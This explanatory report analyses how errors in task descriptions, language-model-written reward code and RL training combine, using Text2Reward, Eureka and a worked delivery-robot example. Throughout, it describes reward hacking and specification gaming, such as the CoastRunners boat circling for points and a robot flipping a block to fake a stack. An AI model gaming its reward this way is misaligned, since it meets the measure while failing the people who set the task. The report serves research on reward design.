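# How errors combine when a language model turns a task description into reward code and a policy is trained on it

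## From task description to reward code to policy

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over thousands or millions of steps, a learning algorithm adjusts the software to increase its total reward. Engineers use the method for robots and game-playing programs, where nobody can write out the right action for every situation. Since 2023, researchers have also used large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, to write the program that computes the reward. A person describes the task in words, the language model turns the words into code, and the learning algorithm uses that code to train the software. Part of what the person wanted can be lost at each stage.

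The rule that training produces is the policy: an observation goes in, an action comes out. For a robot arm the observation might be the joint angles and the position of an object, and the action a small movement of the gripper. The reward function is the program that gives the policy a number for each step or outcome. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

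where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Only the total counts. Leaving γ aside, a reward of 0.1 on each of a hundred steps is worth more than a single reward of 5 for finishing the job, and a designer who thinks about one step at a time can easily miss that.

### Why people have a language model write it

The obvious reward is 1 for success and 0 for everything else. It is often useless for training, because an untrained policy moving at random may never succeed and so has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for progress along the way, which is called reward shaping, and then spend a long time adjusting the amounts. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and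 error.

Describing a task in words is easier than writing a reward function for it. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, give the example of a racing program that should "win races while maintaining good sportsmanship". Most people would recognise this behaviour on sight, but few could write a formula for it. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues optimistically that language captures such concepts directly and that language models bring common-sense physics and social norms to reward design. That may be so, but the learning algorithm still needs a number, so the language model has to convert "sportsmanship" into arithmetic in place of a human.

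A language model could also supply the reward directly, without writing code. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) had a language model read an account of each negotiation or game and answer whether the behaviour matched the user's wishes, then used the answer as the reward. Code has the advantage that a person can inspect it. Training still produces a set of neural-network weights, as the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) points out, so the reward code is the last thing in the chain that anyone can read.

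Here is a short piece of it. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, gave GPT-4 the instruction to pick up a cube and lift it by 0.2 metres. Condensed, and with plainer names, one of the functions it wrote looks like this:

```
reward  = -0.4 * distance(gripper, cube)
reward += 0.2 if holding(cube) else 0
reward -= 0.4 * abs(cube_height - goal_height)
if cube_height >= goal_height:
    reward += 0.1 * (cube_height - goal_height)
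reward -= 0.01 * size_of(action)
```

The first line subtracts 0.4 for every metre between the gripper and the cube. The next adds 0.2 while the gripper holds the cube. The code then subtracts 0.4 for every metre between the cube's height and the goal height, and adds 0.1 for every metre the cube rises above the goal. The last line discourages large movements.

Most reviewers would probably pass this. It is wrong by two centimetres. The code measures height at the cube's centre, and the cube is four centimetres tall, so the centre starts two centimetres above the table and has to reach 22 to have risen by 20. The expert-written function for the same task allows for this. The generated one has its maximum at 20: above that height the policy loses 0.4 per metre and regains only 0.1. A policy that maximised this code exactly would hold the cube just short of success for as long as the episode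 lasted. (Xie and colleagues trace the weakness of this version to something else, namely that it adds up all the terms at once where better versions reward approaching, grasping and lifting in turn.)

### Three stages and their typical errors

The chain has three stages, each a translation: intention into description, description into reward code, and reward code into policy.

A description usually goes wrong by leaving something out. When Xie and colleagues asked for a simulated four-legged robot to "lie down", they did not specify which way up, and the trained robot lay down the wrong way. A user who asks a robot to open a cabinet may not think to mention the handle, and a robot that pulls at the edge of the door has still followed the instruction. Language models are not especially good at noticing such gaps. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) tested current models on tasks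 in general, not reward code, and found that they recovered the task a user had in mind from an underspecified description between 22% and 32% of the time on average. People did better than every model. Longer descriptions do not reliably solve the problem. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) found that one coding system did markedly better with the vaguer of two descriptions.

When a language model turns a description into reward code, errors that crash the program are harmless because running it exposes them. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) found that first drafts often contain syntax errors or refer to variables that do not exist. Xie and colleagues cut the share of failing programs from 10% to nearly zero by feeding the error messages back to the model. The dangerous errors are those that let the program run. The code may rest on a misreading, as with the cube's height or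 when a model mixes up the numbers that stand for a robot's actions, or it may give the right things the wrong weights. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds, including rewards for single steps that outweighed the reward for finishing. An omission can even look like an improvement. In one door-opening task, the generated code left out the final part, steadying the door, and training went better than with the experts' reward because the policy had less to learn.

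Training can fail because the policy never learns much or because it learns the wrong thing. The second kind of failure takes two forms. In reward hacking, the policy scores well on the reward code through behaviour that the person would rate badly. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the policy turned the red block upside down instead. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward can be entirely correct, but the policy learns to pursue something that happened to coincide with the goal during training, and keeps pursuing it in new situations where the two differ. If the cube stood in the same corner of the table in every training episode, a policy might learn to reach for the corner, and nobody would know until someone moved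 the cube.

### The boat race

The standard example of reward hacking is older than language models that write rewards. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports on a policy trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming it would reflect finishing the race.

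The policy found an isolated lagoon where the boat could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to reach them just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20% higher than human players.

Krakovna and colleagues class this as shaping gone wrong. A known form of shaping would have made the circling worthless. It assigns every situation s a potential Φ(s), such as the distance covered along the course, and rewards a move from s to s′ with γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount. Without discounting, a full circle earns exactly zero because the boat ends where it began. Shaping of this form does not change which policy is best. However, a language model is not required to write rewards this way, and Wang and colleagues note that the model-written rewards in their experiments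 carry no such guarantee.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the total under one and lowers it under the other. If every policy is available, including ones that act partly at random, then any two reward functions that rank policies differently are hackable, unless one of them is constant and so ranks no policy above another. If the set of policies is finite, some pairs that rank policies differently are not hackable. The theorem shows only that a harmful change of policy exists, and training may never find it. But Krakovna and colleagues argue that a better learning algorithm is more likely to find it, since a slight misstatement that a weak learner never exploits can lead a strong one to a quite different solution.

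The boat race involved no language model. People designed the game's score, and other people adopted it as a reward. An engineer who writes a reward for their own task goes from intention to code without having to explain the task to anyone. Using a language model adds a stage, because the person must now put the task into words, and it replaces the human who would have written the reward code.

Human experts have never been very reliable at translating a task into a reward function. Booth and colleagues also asked 30 experts to train the best policy they could in a simple grid world, and 53% of them wrote reward functions whose best policy departed significantly from what they intended. This was usually because of the one-step-at-a-time thinking mentioned above: the experts rated how good each situation was without accounting for the algorithm adding up the ratings. In the version of the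 world that the researchers used for their own experiments, food lies in one corner and water in another, the simulated creature can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. If the reward function includes a reward for quenching thirst, as seems natural, and makes it as large as the reward for being fed, the best policy is to stay by the water and drink. Any criticism of reward code from a language model should take human error rates like this into account.

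### Where the chain bends back

Language models can write many candidate reward functions in a few minutes, and someone then has to choose among them. Their reward totals can't be compared directly because each function has its own scale, so a total of 200 under one may be a worse result than 3 under another. Choosing requires a fitness score, a separate measure of the trained policies. Eureka, a widely cited system of this kind, searches for the reward code R that maximizes F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy trained on that code and F is the fitness score. For a humanoid that should run as fast as possible, F is the distance it moves forward from one time step to the next.

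The fitness score is thus a second statement of the task, in numbers, and it may not match the description in words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) concede in *Eureka* that the score may not fully match what people intend. The Gran Turismo researchers add that many tasks have no available score, and that writing one can be as hard as writing the reward. They had a second AI model compare recordings of the trained drivers in pairs, so that model's judgment also helps determine what counts as good driving.

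Most of these systems also run a refinement loop, in which they train a policy on the reward code, report the result to the language model and ask for a revision. The report may consist of training statistics or a person's remarks after watching a video. Using such remarks, Xie and colleagues raised the success rate on a block-stacking task from zero to almost 100% in two rounds when the initial code was reasonably good; poor initial code improved much less. The person giving feedback saw only the video and the learning curve, not the code. This was enough to correct the robot that had been lying down. However, the person could notice an error in their description only in the trained robot's behaviour, several steps after making it, and a video does not show whether the description, the code or the training caused the problem.

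The loop can also reach back to the user's intention, because people often find out what they want by seeing what they get. Ma and colleagues count this as a benefit in the racing study: by watching the trained drivers, users refine their idea of the best one. When the policy helps to shape the intention in this way, errors become easier to correct but harder to measure, because the standard changes as people try to meet it.

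Economists call a person who delegates a task the principal and the one who carries it out the agent. (Reinforcement-learning papers also call the learning software an agent, without implying any delegation.) The person who writes the task description looks much like a principal, but it could be disputed whether a language model or a policy is an agent in the economist's sense.

The rest of this report addresses two questions. The first is whether errors from different stages add up, hide one another, cancel, or grow before they reach the policy. The second is who is responsible for the resulting behaviour when a person wrote only the task description, a language model wrote the reward code, and training produced the policy.

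## A worked example: the delivery robot

To work out exactly what an error cost, one needs the person's wishes as a number, and real people almost never supply one. An invented case can simply assume it. Suppose the manager of an office building wants a robot to carry parcels along the corridors, and suppose training can produce only four policies, with these hourly results:

| Policy | Deliveries | Pickups | Near-collisions | Value to the manager |
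|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Brisk | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Reckless | 14 | 14 | 5 | −1 |
| Shuffling | 1 | 60 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is deliveries minus three times near-collisions, because this manager would give up three deliveries to avoid one near-collision. This formula is the intended objective, which is what the person wants from the behaviour, including anything they didn't state. The brisk robot scores highest, at 8.5, and the careful robot is close behind. The reckless robot makes the most deliveries, but its score is negative, so the manager would be better off with no robot. The shuffling robot picks up a parcel and puts it down sixty times an hour, and delivers one.

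A policy's true loss is how far it falls short of the best available policy by the manager's standard. The loss is 0.5 for the careful policy, 7.5 for the shuffling policy and 9.5 for the reckless policy, so the true loss in this building can't exceed 9.5.

In the next table, D, P and C stand for hourly deliveries, pickups and near-collisions. Each row shows one version of the reward code and the total reward each policy would earn under it. For now, we assume that training always finds the policy with the highest total.

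| Reward code | Careful | Brisk | Reckless | Shuffling | Training picks | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D − 3C (as intended) | 8 | 8.5 | −1 | 1 | Brisk | 0 |
| D | 8 | 10 | 14 | 1 | Reckless | 9.5 |
| D − C | 8 | 9.5 | 9 | 1 | Brisk | 0 |
| D − 0.8C | 8 | 9.6 | 10 | 1 | Reckless | 9.5 |
| 2D − 3C | 16 | 18.5 | 13 | 2 | Brisk | 0 |
| 2D − C | 16 | 19.5 | 23 | 2 | Reckless | 9.5 |
| P | 8 | 10 | 14 | 60 | Shuffling | 7.5 |
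| P − 3C | 8 | 8.5 | −1 | 60 | Shuffling | 7.5 |

### Errors in the description and the code

The manager types "deliver fast", and a language model turns that into code that only adds a point for each delivery. The code translates the instruction without error. The reckless policy earns 14 points and the brisk policy earns 10. The true loss is 9.5, all of it from what the manager left out.

Given the same two words, another language model might also subtract a point for each near-collision. This is wrong by either standard, since the description doesn't mention collisions and the manager minds them three times as much as that penalty implies. But brisk now scores 9.5 and reckless scores 9, so the loss is zero. This is an example of cancellation, in which an error at one stage undoes the effect of an error at another. Cancellation is a problem for anyone who audits the chain one stage at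 a time. A reviewer who compares the code with the description will find a line that nobody requested, but deleting it would raise the manager's loss from zero to 9.5.

The rescue is also sensitive to the size of the penalty. With a penalty of w per near-collision, brisk earns 10 − 0.5w and reckless earns 14 − 5w, so reckless earns more whenever w is below 8/9, or about 0.89. With a penalty of 0.8, reckless wins by 10 to 9.6. Lowering the penalty from 1 to 0.8 therefore raises the true loss from zero to its maximum. This is amplification, in which a small error at one stage becomes a large loss at a later one.

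Xu (2025) proves a general version of this in *The Policy Cliff*, a paper mainly about training language models by reinforcement learning. If the reward for any single step changes by at most some small amount, the highest total a policy can earn changes by at most 1/(1 − γ) times that amount, where γ is the discount factor. The policy that earns it can still switch abruptly wherever two actions tie. At w = 8/9, brisk and reckless both earn about 9.56, but the manager gets a robot worth 8.5 on one side of that point and −1 on the other. The training score doesn't reveal this drop. If anything, it is misleading, because the winning total is higher under the bad penalty (10) than under the good one (9.5).

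Xu also proves that rewarding the policy for acting partly at random, known as entropy regularisation, removes the jump with some loss of performance. As a rough illustration, suppose the robot picks its driving style at random each hour, with probability proportional to e raised to the style's total. Penalties of 0.8 and 1 then give average true values of 3.2 and 5.3. The average true value now changes gradually with the penalty, but even the better penalty gives far less than the 8.5 it gave before.

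Setting the penalty too high does much less damage than setting it too low. The careful policy overtakes the brisk one only above w = 4, and ending up with the careful policy loses 0.5. In this building, at least, someone unsure of the right weight should guess high.

Two errors can also compound, so that they do harm together even though each is harmless alone. Suppose the manager mentions near-collisions but describes each one as about as bad as losing a single delivery. If the code is otherwise correct, it computes D − C, and brisk wins. Suppose instead that the manager describes the penalty correctly, but the code counts each delivery twice, once when the robot reaches the door and again when it lets go of the parcel. The code then computes 2D − 3C, and brisk wins easily. With both errors, the code computes 2D − C, reckless wins by 23 to 19.5, and the loss is 9.5.

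Only the ratio of the penalty to the delivery reward affects which of these policies wins. The manager's ratio is 3, and it could shrink by a factor of 27/8, or about 3.4, before reckless took over. The understated penalty divides it by 3 and the double counting divides it by 2. Either fits within the margin, but together they divide it by 6. (Some economic models of large firms multiply losses from one layer of managers to the next in a similar way.)

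### Two bugs, one repaired

Suppose the task is again "deliver fast", but the language model writes code that gives the point at pickup instead of at the door. Shuffling earns 60 and the loss is 7.5. Anyone who watches the robot for a minute will see the problem and report it. The language model then moves the reward to the door, and the next round of training produces the reckless robot. The repair is correct, but the loss rises from 7.5 to 9.5 because the pickup bug had been masking the omission. If the fitness score counts deliveries, it rises from 1 to 14, and the revision looks like a large improvement.

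Repairing only the omission puts the full collision penalty in place but leaves pickups rewarded, so shuffling still earns 60 and the loss stays at 7.5. The two repairs together remove the loss completely, but an engineer who tried each one separately and kept only those that reduced the true loss would keep neither.

The shuffling robot is an exaggerated example, but Wang and colleagues measured similar failures in key-and-door puzzles, where policies collected rewards for intermediate steps without finishing the task.

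### What weak training hides

Training does not always find the highest total. Under the deliveries-only code, a short run might discover the careful and brisk driving styles but not the reckless one. It would then settle on brisk driving, 4 points short of the best total, with a true loss of zero. The omission is still in the description and the code, so a longer run or a better learning algorithm will find the reckless style and make the robot worse.

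In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt looked for this pattern in four environments with deliberately flawed rewards. They varied the learner's capability through factors such as model size, action resolution and training time. More capable learners often earned more under the flawed reward and less under the true one. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply at a threshold, as it does for the delivery robot when training first produces the reckless style.

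This is a problem for refinement loops that judge a draft on a brief trial. Wang and colleagues, for example, tried each draft for 500 training episodes in their grid puzzles, then trained on the final version for 3,000. A draft with an omission could look fine at 500 episodes and fail at 3,000 because the policy had become better at earning the reward.

### A bound on the loss

The size of the errors does put some limit on the damage. Write U(π) for the value of a policy π by the intended objective, V₁(π) for its value by the description taken literally, and V₂(π) for its total under the reward code. Suppose that for every policy U and V₁ differ by at most e₁, and V₁ and V₂ by at most e₂. Suppose also that training produces a policy p whose total under the code is within d of the highest possible. Then the true loss is at most

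2(e₁ + e₂) + d

To prove it, let b be the best policy by the intended objective, and let x(π) = V₂(π) − U(π), the amount by which the code overvalues π. Training falls short by at most d, so V₂(p) ≥ V₂(b) − d. Replacing each V₂ by U + x and rearranging gives

U(b) − U(p) ≤ x(p) − x(b) + d

The left side is the true loss. The overvaluation x is the sum of the errors from the first two stages, so for any policy it lies between −(e₁ + e₂) and e₁ + e₂. Two numbers in that range differ by at most 2(e₁ + e₂), which completes the proof.

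The factor of 2 allows for the worst combination, in which the code overvalues the policy that training picks and undervalues the best one, both to the full extent. When that happens the loss can equal the bound, so e₁, e₂ and d alone cannot yield a better one. For the delivery robot, however, the bound is very loose:

| Case | e₁ | e₂ | d | Bound | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries only | 15 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 9.5 |
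| Unasked penalty of 1 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Unasked penalty of 0.8 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 38 | 9.5 |
| Pickups counted as deliveries | 15 | 59 | 0 | 148 | 7.5 |
| Deliveries only, weak training | 15 | 0 | 4 | 34 | 0 |

The 15 comes from the reckless robot, whose five near-collisions are worth −15 to the manager and 0 under the description. The 59 comes from the shuffling robot's surplus pickups. No policy here can lose more than 9.5, so a bound of 30 doesn't help the manager. The bound also moves in the wrong direction, because adding the penalty that the description didn't ask for raises it from 30 to 40 while removing the loss.

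Some of the looseness comes from adding the two stages' errors as if they always pushed the same way, which ignores any cancellation between them. The rest comes from the "any policy" condition, which lets a single badly misvalued policy set the bound even if training never picks it. The inequality in the middle of the proof avoids both problems. With the unasked penalty of 1, p and b are both brisk, so the inequality gives a loss of exactly zero. But using it requires knowing which policy training will produce, and anyone who knew that could check the robot's behavior directly.

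The bound can still rule out the reckless policy for some reward code. If the reward is D − wC, the largest combined error is 5 × |3 − w|, which again comes from the reckless robot. If we use that figure in place of e₁ + e₂ and assume perfect training, the bound falls below 9.5 whenever w is within 0.95 of 3, which rules out the reckless policy. In fact, perfect training would avoid the reckless policy for any w above 8/9.

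In realistic cases, there may be no usable figure for the largest error. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) report in *Correlated Proxies* that a proxy, a reward that stands in for the true one, can differ from it by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. They therefore reject definitions of a good proxy that cap the difference in every state.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Some very large changes to a reward do no harm at all. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this for potential-based shaping, the form that would have made the circling boat's laps worthless. Over T steps, discounting as usual, the added terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) sum to

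γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If training continues indefinitely, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to nothing. What remains is −Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting situation, which is the same whatever the policy does afterwards. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the order of policies stays as it was.

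Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant or adding a potential-based term is safe, but without further assumptions about the environment, any other change can make a worse policy score best in some environment. The code that counted deliveries twice doubled one term of the reward and left the other unchanged, so it was not guaranteed to be safe.

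Potential-based shaping would let a designer reward pickups without rewarding the shuffling. If the potential Φ is 1 while the robot holds a parcel and 0 otherwise, then without discounting, picking up a parcel adds 1 to the reward and putting it down subtracts 1, so sixty rounds of shuffling add nothing. With discounting, small penalties for each step spent carrying keep the discounted total at zero. A bonus given only once per parcel would also stop the shuffling, but Wang and colleagues note that one-time bonuses can still change which behaviour earns the most reward.

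Language models could supply the potential instead of writing the whole reward. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) have a language model score the policy's progress in each situation between 0 and 1, and use the score as Φ. They argue that even arbitrarily wrong scores can then only slow learning down. They tried four potentials in a three-state world where walking forward twice earns 1 and every hesitation subtracts 0.1. Walking forward remained the best policy with all four, including one whose values were 10 to 20 times the size of the ordinary reward.

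Müller and Kudenko (2026) note in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* that in tasks where episodes end, the potential of every final state must be zero. Otherwise the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the return and depends on where and when the policy finishes. Hounwanou and colleagues' small world has a final state, and at least one of their potentials is not zero there. This did not change the best policy, but it could have. With their discount of 0.9, a potential of −5 on the final state and 0 elsewhere would make finishing worth 0.9 − 0.81 × 5 = −3.15, which is less than the −1 for standing still forever.

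The other condition is that the subgoal stays fixed. Hounwanou and colleagues have the language model break the task into steps, such as "fetch the parcel" and "take it to the door", and score progress towards the current one. Their formula uses the same subgoal for both potentials in a step, so the terms no longer cancel when the subgoal changes. After fetching a parcel, the robot has collected the full progress score for fetching, and the next sum starts from a score near zero for carrying. If it then puts the parcel down and the planner sends it to fetch again, it can collect the fetching score a second time, like the shuffling robot. Scoring the new situation against the new subgoal would restore the cancellation, but the proof as written covers only stretches with a fixed subgoal.

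Even when both conditions are met, shaping only preserves the best policy under the reward it is added to. If that reward counts deliveries but ignores collisions because the manager left them out, the best policy is still reckless after shaping.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

A bound on the size of errors is different from a guarantee about the order of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which studies learned simulators as well as rewards, argues that safety depends on the order. If one policy is really better than another, the approximation should not rank it as worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) had built the formal theory for rewards on the same idea in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (also published as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*). A pair of reward functions is hackable if switching from one available policy to another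 can raise the total for one function and lower it for the other. An unhackable proxy may still score two policies equally even when the person would prefer one of them.

D − C is a hackable proxy for the manager's objective by this definition, because it gives reckless 9 and careful 8, while the manager strongly prefers careful. But training picks brisk, and the manager loses nothing. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict. Pan and colleagues report that their flawed rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings.

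For the delivery robot, the unhackable penalties w are those from 2.6 to 4. Brisk must not score below careful, so w can be at most 4. Careful must not score below reckless, so w must be at least 1.2. Shuffling must not score below reckless either, because the manager values shuffling at 1 and reckless at −1, and this raises the minimum to 2.6. Without the shuffling robot the minimum would be 1.2, so whether a penalty is hackable depends partly on policies that nobody would want.

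Skalse and colleagues prove their theorem about finite sets of policies by gradually changing the true reward towards one that reverses the order of some pair. Just before the order reverses, the pair must tie, and a proxy with such a tie ranks the policies differently from the true reward without being hackable. For example, as the manager's penalty rises from 3, the brisk and careful policies tie at exactly 4 and swap places above 4.

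*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the theorem fails when the policies' visit counts, meaning how often each policy takes each action in each situation, all lie on a straight line. Each reward's total then rises steadily along the line, falls steadily, or stays constant. Two rewards whose totals are not constant therefore either agree on every pair of policies or disagree on every pair, with no mixed cases. The correction is small because policies rarely line up like this.

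With infinitely many policies, the safe range disappears. Suppose the robot can choose its driving style at random each hour, and one policy drives briskly 94% of the time and recklessly 6%. It averages 10.24 deliveries and 0.77 near-collisions, which the manager values at 7.93, slightly less than the 8 for always driving carefully. Under a penalty of 2.8, it earns 8.08, slightly more than always driving carefully. So even a penalty that is nearly right reverses the ranking of some pair of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that this also holds among policies close to the best. But the manager loses only 0.07 from this reversal, which may explain why they suggest ignoring reversals below some threshold.

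Leaving things out of a reward is sometimes safe. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. One that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it favours cleaning the attic over cleaning both other rooms. Their rule of thumb is that omissions are fine if everything omitted matters less, taken together, than any single thing included, and leaving near-collisions out of the delivery robot's reward falls far short of that standard.

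Laidlaw and colleagues offer a looser definition that fits the delivery robot better. They start from an existing way of behaving, the base policy, and call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a worse true result than the base policy did. Suppose the base policy is careful driving, which has no near-collisions. The deliveries-only reward then matches the manager's objective perfectly on everything the robot does. Optimising that reward scores −1 on the manager's objective, compared with 8 for careful driving, so it counts as hacking. Optimising the reward with a penalty of 1 scores 8.5, which is better than careful driving and so isn't hacking. The omission in the deliveries-only reward is easy to miss because only behaviour that has not happened yet would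 reveal it. As a remedy, Laidlaw and colleagues penalise the policy during training for visiting situations and taking actions that the base policy seldom would.

### Wrong rewards that help

Theorems about the best policy, or about how a reward ranks policies, don't cover how training reaches a policy. Training starts from some policy and changes it in small steps, and it can take an extremely long time to reach a policy that the reward ranks highest. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, because of this, the same kind of reward error can be harmful, harmless or helpful, depending on the starting policy.

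They simplify the setting a good deal. The policy receives one fixed input, makes one choice from a finite list of outputs and collects a reward, so there are no sequences of actions. Each output has a score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, with no sampling noise. For the main theorem they also assume that the outputs have no features in common. The score of an output y then changes at the rate

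π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is its current probability, r(y) its reward and V the average reward under the current policy.

The first factor causes the trouble. Suppose the delivery robot chooses a driving style only once, and its policy starts out choosing careful 90% of the time, reckless 9% and brisk 1%. Suppose also that the reward is exactly what the manager wants. The average reward is then about 7.2. Careful's score rises at a rate of 0.9 × 0.805, or about 0.72, and brisk's at 0.01 × 1.305, or about 0.013. Brisk is the best style and careful the second best, but brisk's score rises more than fifty times more slowly because the policy rarely tries it, and its probability falls at first.

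Later the gains nearly stop. As the policy concentrates on careful, the average reward approaches 8 and careful's advantage approaches zero. Brisk still has an advantage of 0.5, but that is multiplied by its tiny probability, so training stalls close to the mediocre choice. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay grows without limit as the best output's starting probability, q, shrinks. Escaping the mediocre output takes time at least proportional to q^(−14/13), compared with at most proportional to 1/q when the mediocre output earns the lowest possible reward.

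So a wrong reward can be the better one to train on. If careful driving gets −1, as if it were as bad as reckless driving, the average starts at about −0.9 and only brisk driving is above it. The score for brisk driving rises at 0.094, seven times faster than before, and the other two scores fall. Training moves directly toward the policy the manager wanted, even though the reward is badly wrong about careful driving.

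Some harmful errors lead to the familiar problem of reward hacking, where training ends on a bad output because it earns more reward than the best one. Others give a middling reward to a bad output that is common at the start of training. This reward is too low for training to settle on that output permanently, but training can still stall there.

An error is usually harmless if the wrong reward is still below the starting average, because training then doesn't make the output more likely. An error also does little harm if the policy almost never produces the output at the start. This case is close to the weak training described above. If the robot almost never drives recklessly at the start, leaving collisions out of the reward barely affects training. But the proof covers only a limited training time, and the longer that time is, the rarer the behavior must be at the start, exponentially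 so. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that an omission that is harmless in a short run will stay harmless in a long one.

A delivery robot makes thousands of decisions an hour, and Shang and colleagues leave longer sequences of decisions to future work. They tested one consequence on a real language model by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to write answers that satisfied two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave a full point for satisfying both and nothing otherwise. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, the model could end up learning only that one with partial credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well.

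This should worry anyone who uses shaped reward code, which is mostly partial credit. But in some of Shang and colleagues' other runs, the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

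## Eureka and its successors: rewards selected by a score

Nobody can tell from reading a reward program how well a policy will train on it, because that also depends on the learning algorithm and on where training starts. Eureka therefore trains a policy on every candidate program and selects among the programs by the policies' fitness scores.

### How the search works

Ma and colleagues give GPT-4 the task description, some general advice on writing rewards, and the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the policy can observe. A person also supplies the fitness score, and GPT-4 sees the results but not the formula behind them. Each round then goes as follows:

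1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently of one another.
2. The system trains one policy on each program that runs.
3. It computes the fitness score of each policy and picks the best program.
4. It writes a report on that program, listing the fitness score and the value of each reward term at regular points during training.
5. GPT-4 reads the program and the report, and writes 16 revisions.

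Ma and colleagues ran the search five times per task, with five rounds in each run, so they could test up to 400 reward programs for a single task. They then trained five new policies on the highest-scoring program and averaged the results.

Cutting the term-by-term report down to the fitness score alone lowered the average result on nine of the tasks by 28.6%. The report comes with advice to GPT-4 that if a term's value hardly changes during training, the algorithm is failing to optimise it, and GPT-4 should consider rescaling, rewriting or discarding it. But a safety penalty can also stay constant because the robot is behaving safely. If the delivery robot drove carefully throughout training, its collision penalty would be zero in every line of the report, and GPT-4 would consider discarding it if it followed the advice.

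### Better scores from unfamiliar rewards

The test covered 29 simulated tasks. Nine came with Isaac Gym, a robot simulator from NVIDIA, and in the other 20 a pair of robot hands manipulated objects such as scissors, doors and pens. Researchers had already written rewards for all 29 tasks. Eureka's rewards matched or beat the researchers' on all nine Isaac tasks and on 15 of the other 20. The total is 24 out of 29, or 83%, so the abstract's claim that Eureka "outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks" seems to include ties.

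The average improvement was 52%, on a scale where 0 is the result of training directly on the fitness score and 1 is the result of the expert's reward. Ma and colleagues capped each task's result at 3 before averaging because a few were extreme, including 11.98 for one cabinet-opening reward. The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the expert rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka also had the advantage of hundreds of attempts, graded by the same score used in the final comparison.

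The Eureka paper also compared Eureka's rewards with the expert's on the nine Isaac tasks by computing both at every step of a training run and correlating the values. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the expert's but still did better. The correlation tended to be lower on harder tasks, and in a few cases it was negative.

The cabinet reward that reached 11.98 had a correlation of −0.30. It adds three terms. Two reward the gripper for being near the handle, and neither can exceed 1. The third is e raised to 20 times the drawer's opening, so it grows from 1 when the drawer is shut to about 2,400 at an opening of 0.39, where the fitness score counts a success. Once the drawer starts to move, the gripper's position hardly affects the total.

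A generated reward that differs from the expert's is not an error if the score is right. The reward code affects the score only through the policy that training produces, and very different rewards can lead to the same policy. The expert's reward is also only a proxy for the intended objective, so a reward that differs from it may be closer to that objective or further away.

If good rewards often look nothing like the ones experts write, a reader of the code can't treat an odd-looking reward as a warning sign. This removes one of the few checks the reader might have used, so the score has to catch every error.

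It doesn't catch everything. One of the paper's own examples comes from a task in which a robot hand turns an object to a target orientation. After the first round, GPT-4 decided to add a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The code subtracts

e^(−10(s − 5))

whenever the spin speed s is above 5. The minus sign in the exponent makes the penalty shrink as the speed rises. It is 0.90 at a speed of 5.01, 0.37 at 5.1 and less than 0.01 at 5.5, so the code discourages spinning slightly too fast and hardly discourages spinning much too fast. GPT-4's accompanying explanation describes a penalty for large angular velocities. The fitness score rose from 9.29 to 10.43 and the faulty term went through. Since the search trains only one policy per candidate, the rise may have been partly luck. Either way, this score counts how many times in a row the object reaches its target, so a backwards speed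 penalty that doesn't reduce that number will survive.

### What one line of code leaves out

Most of the 29 fitness scores are a single short formula. In the kettle task's description, the policy must hold a kettle in one hand and a bucket in the other, and pour the water from the kettle into the bucket. But the score counts a success whenever the kettle's spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, so a policy could succeed without tilting the kettle.

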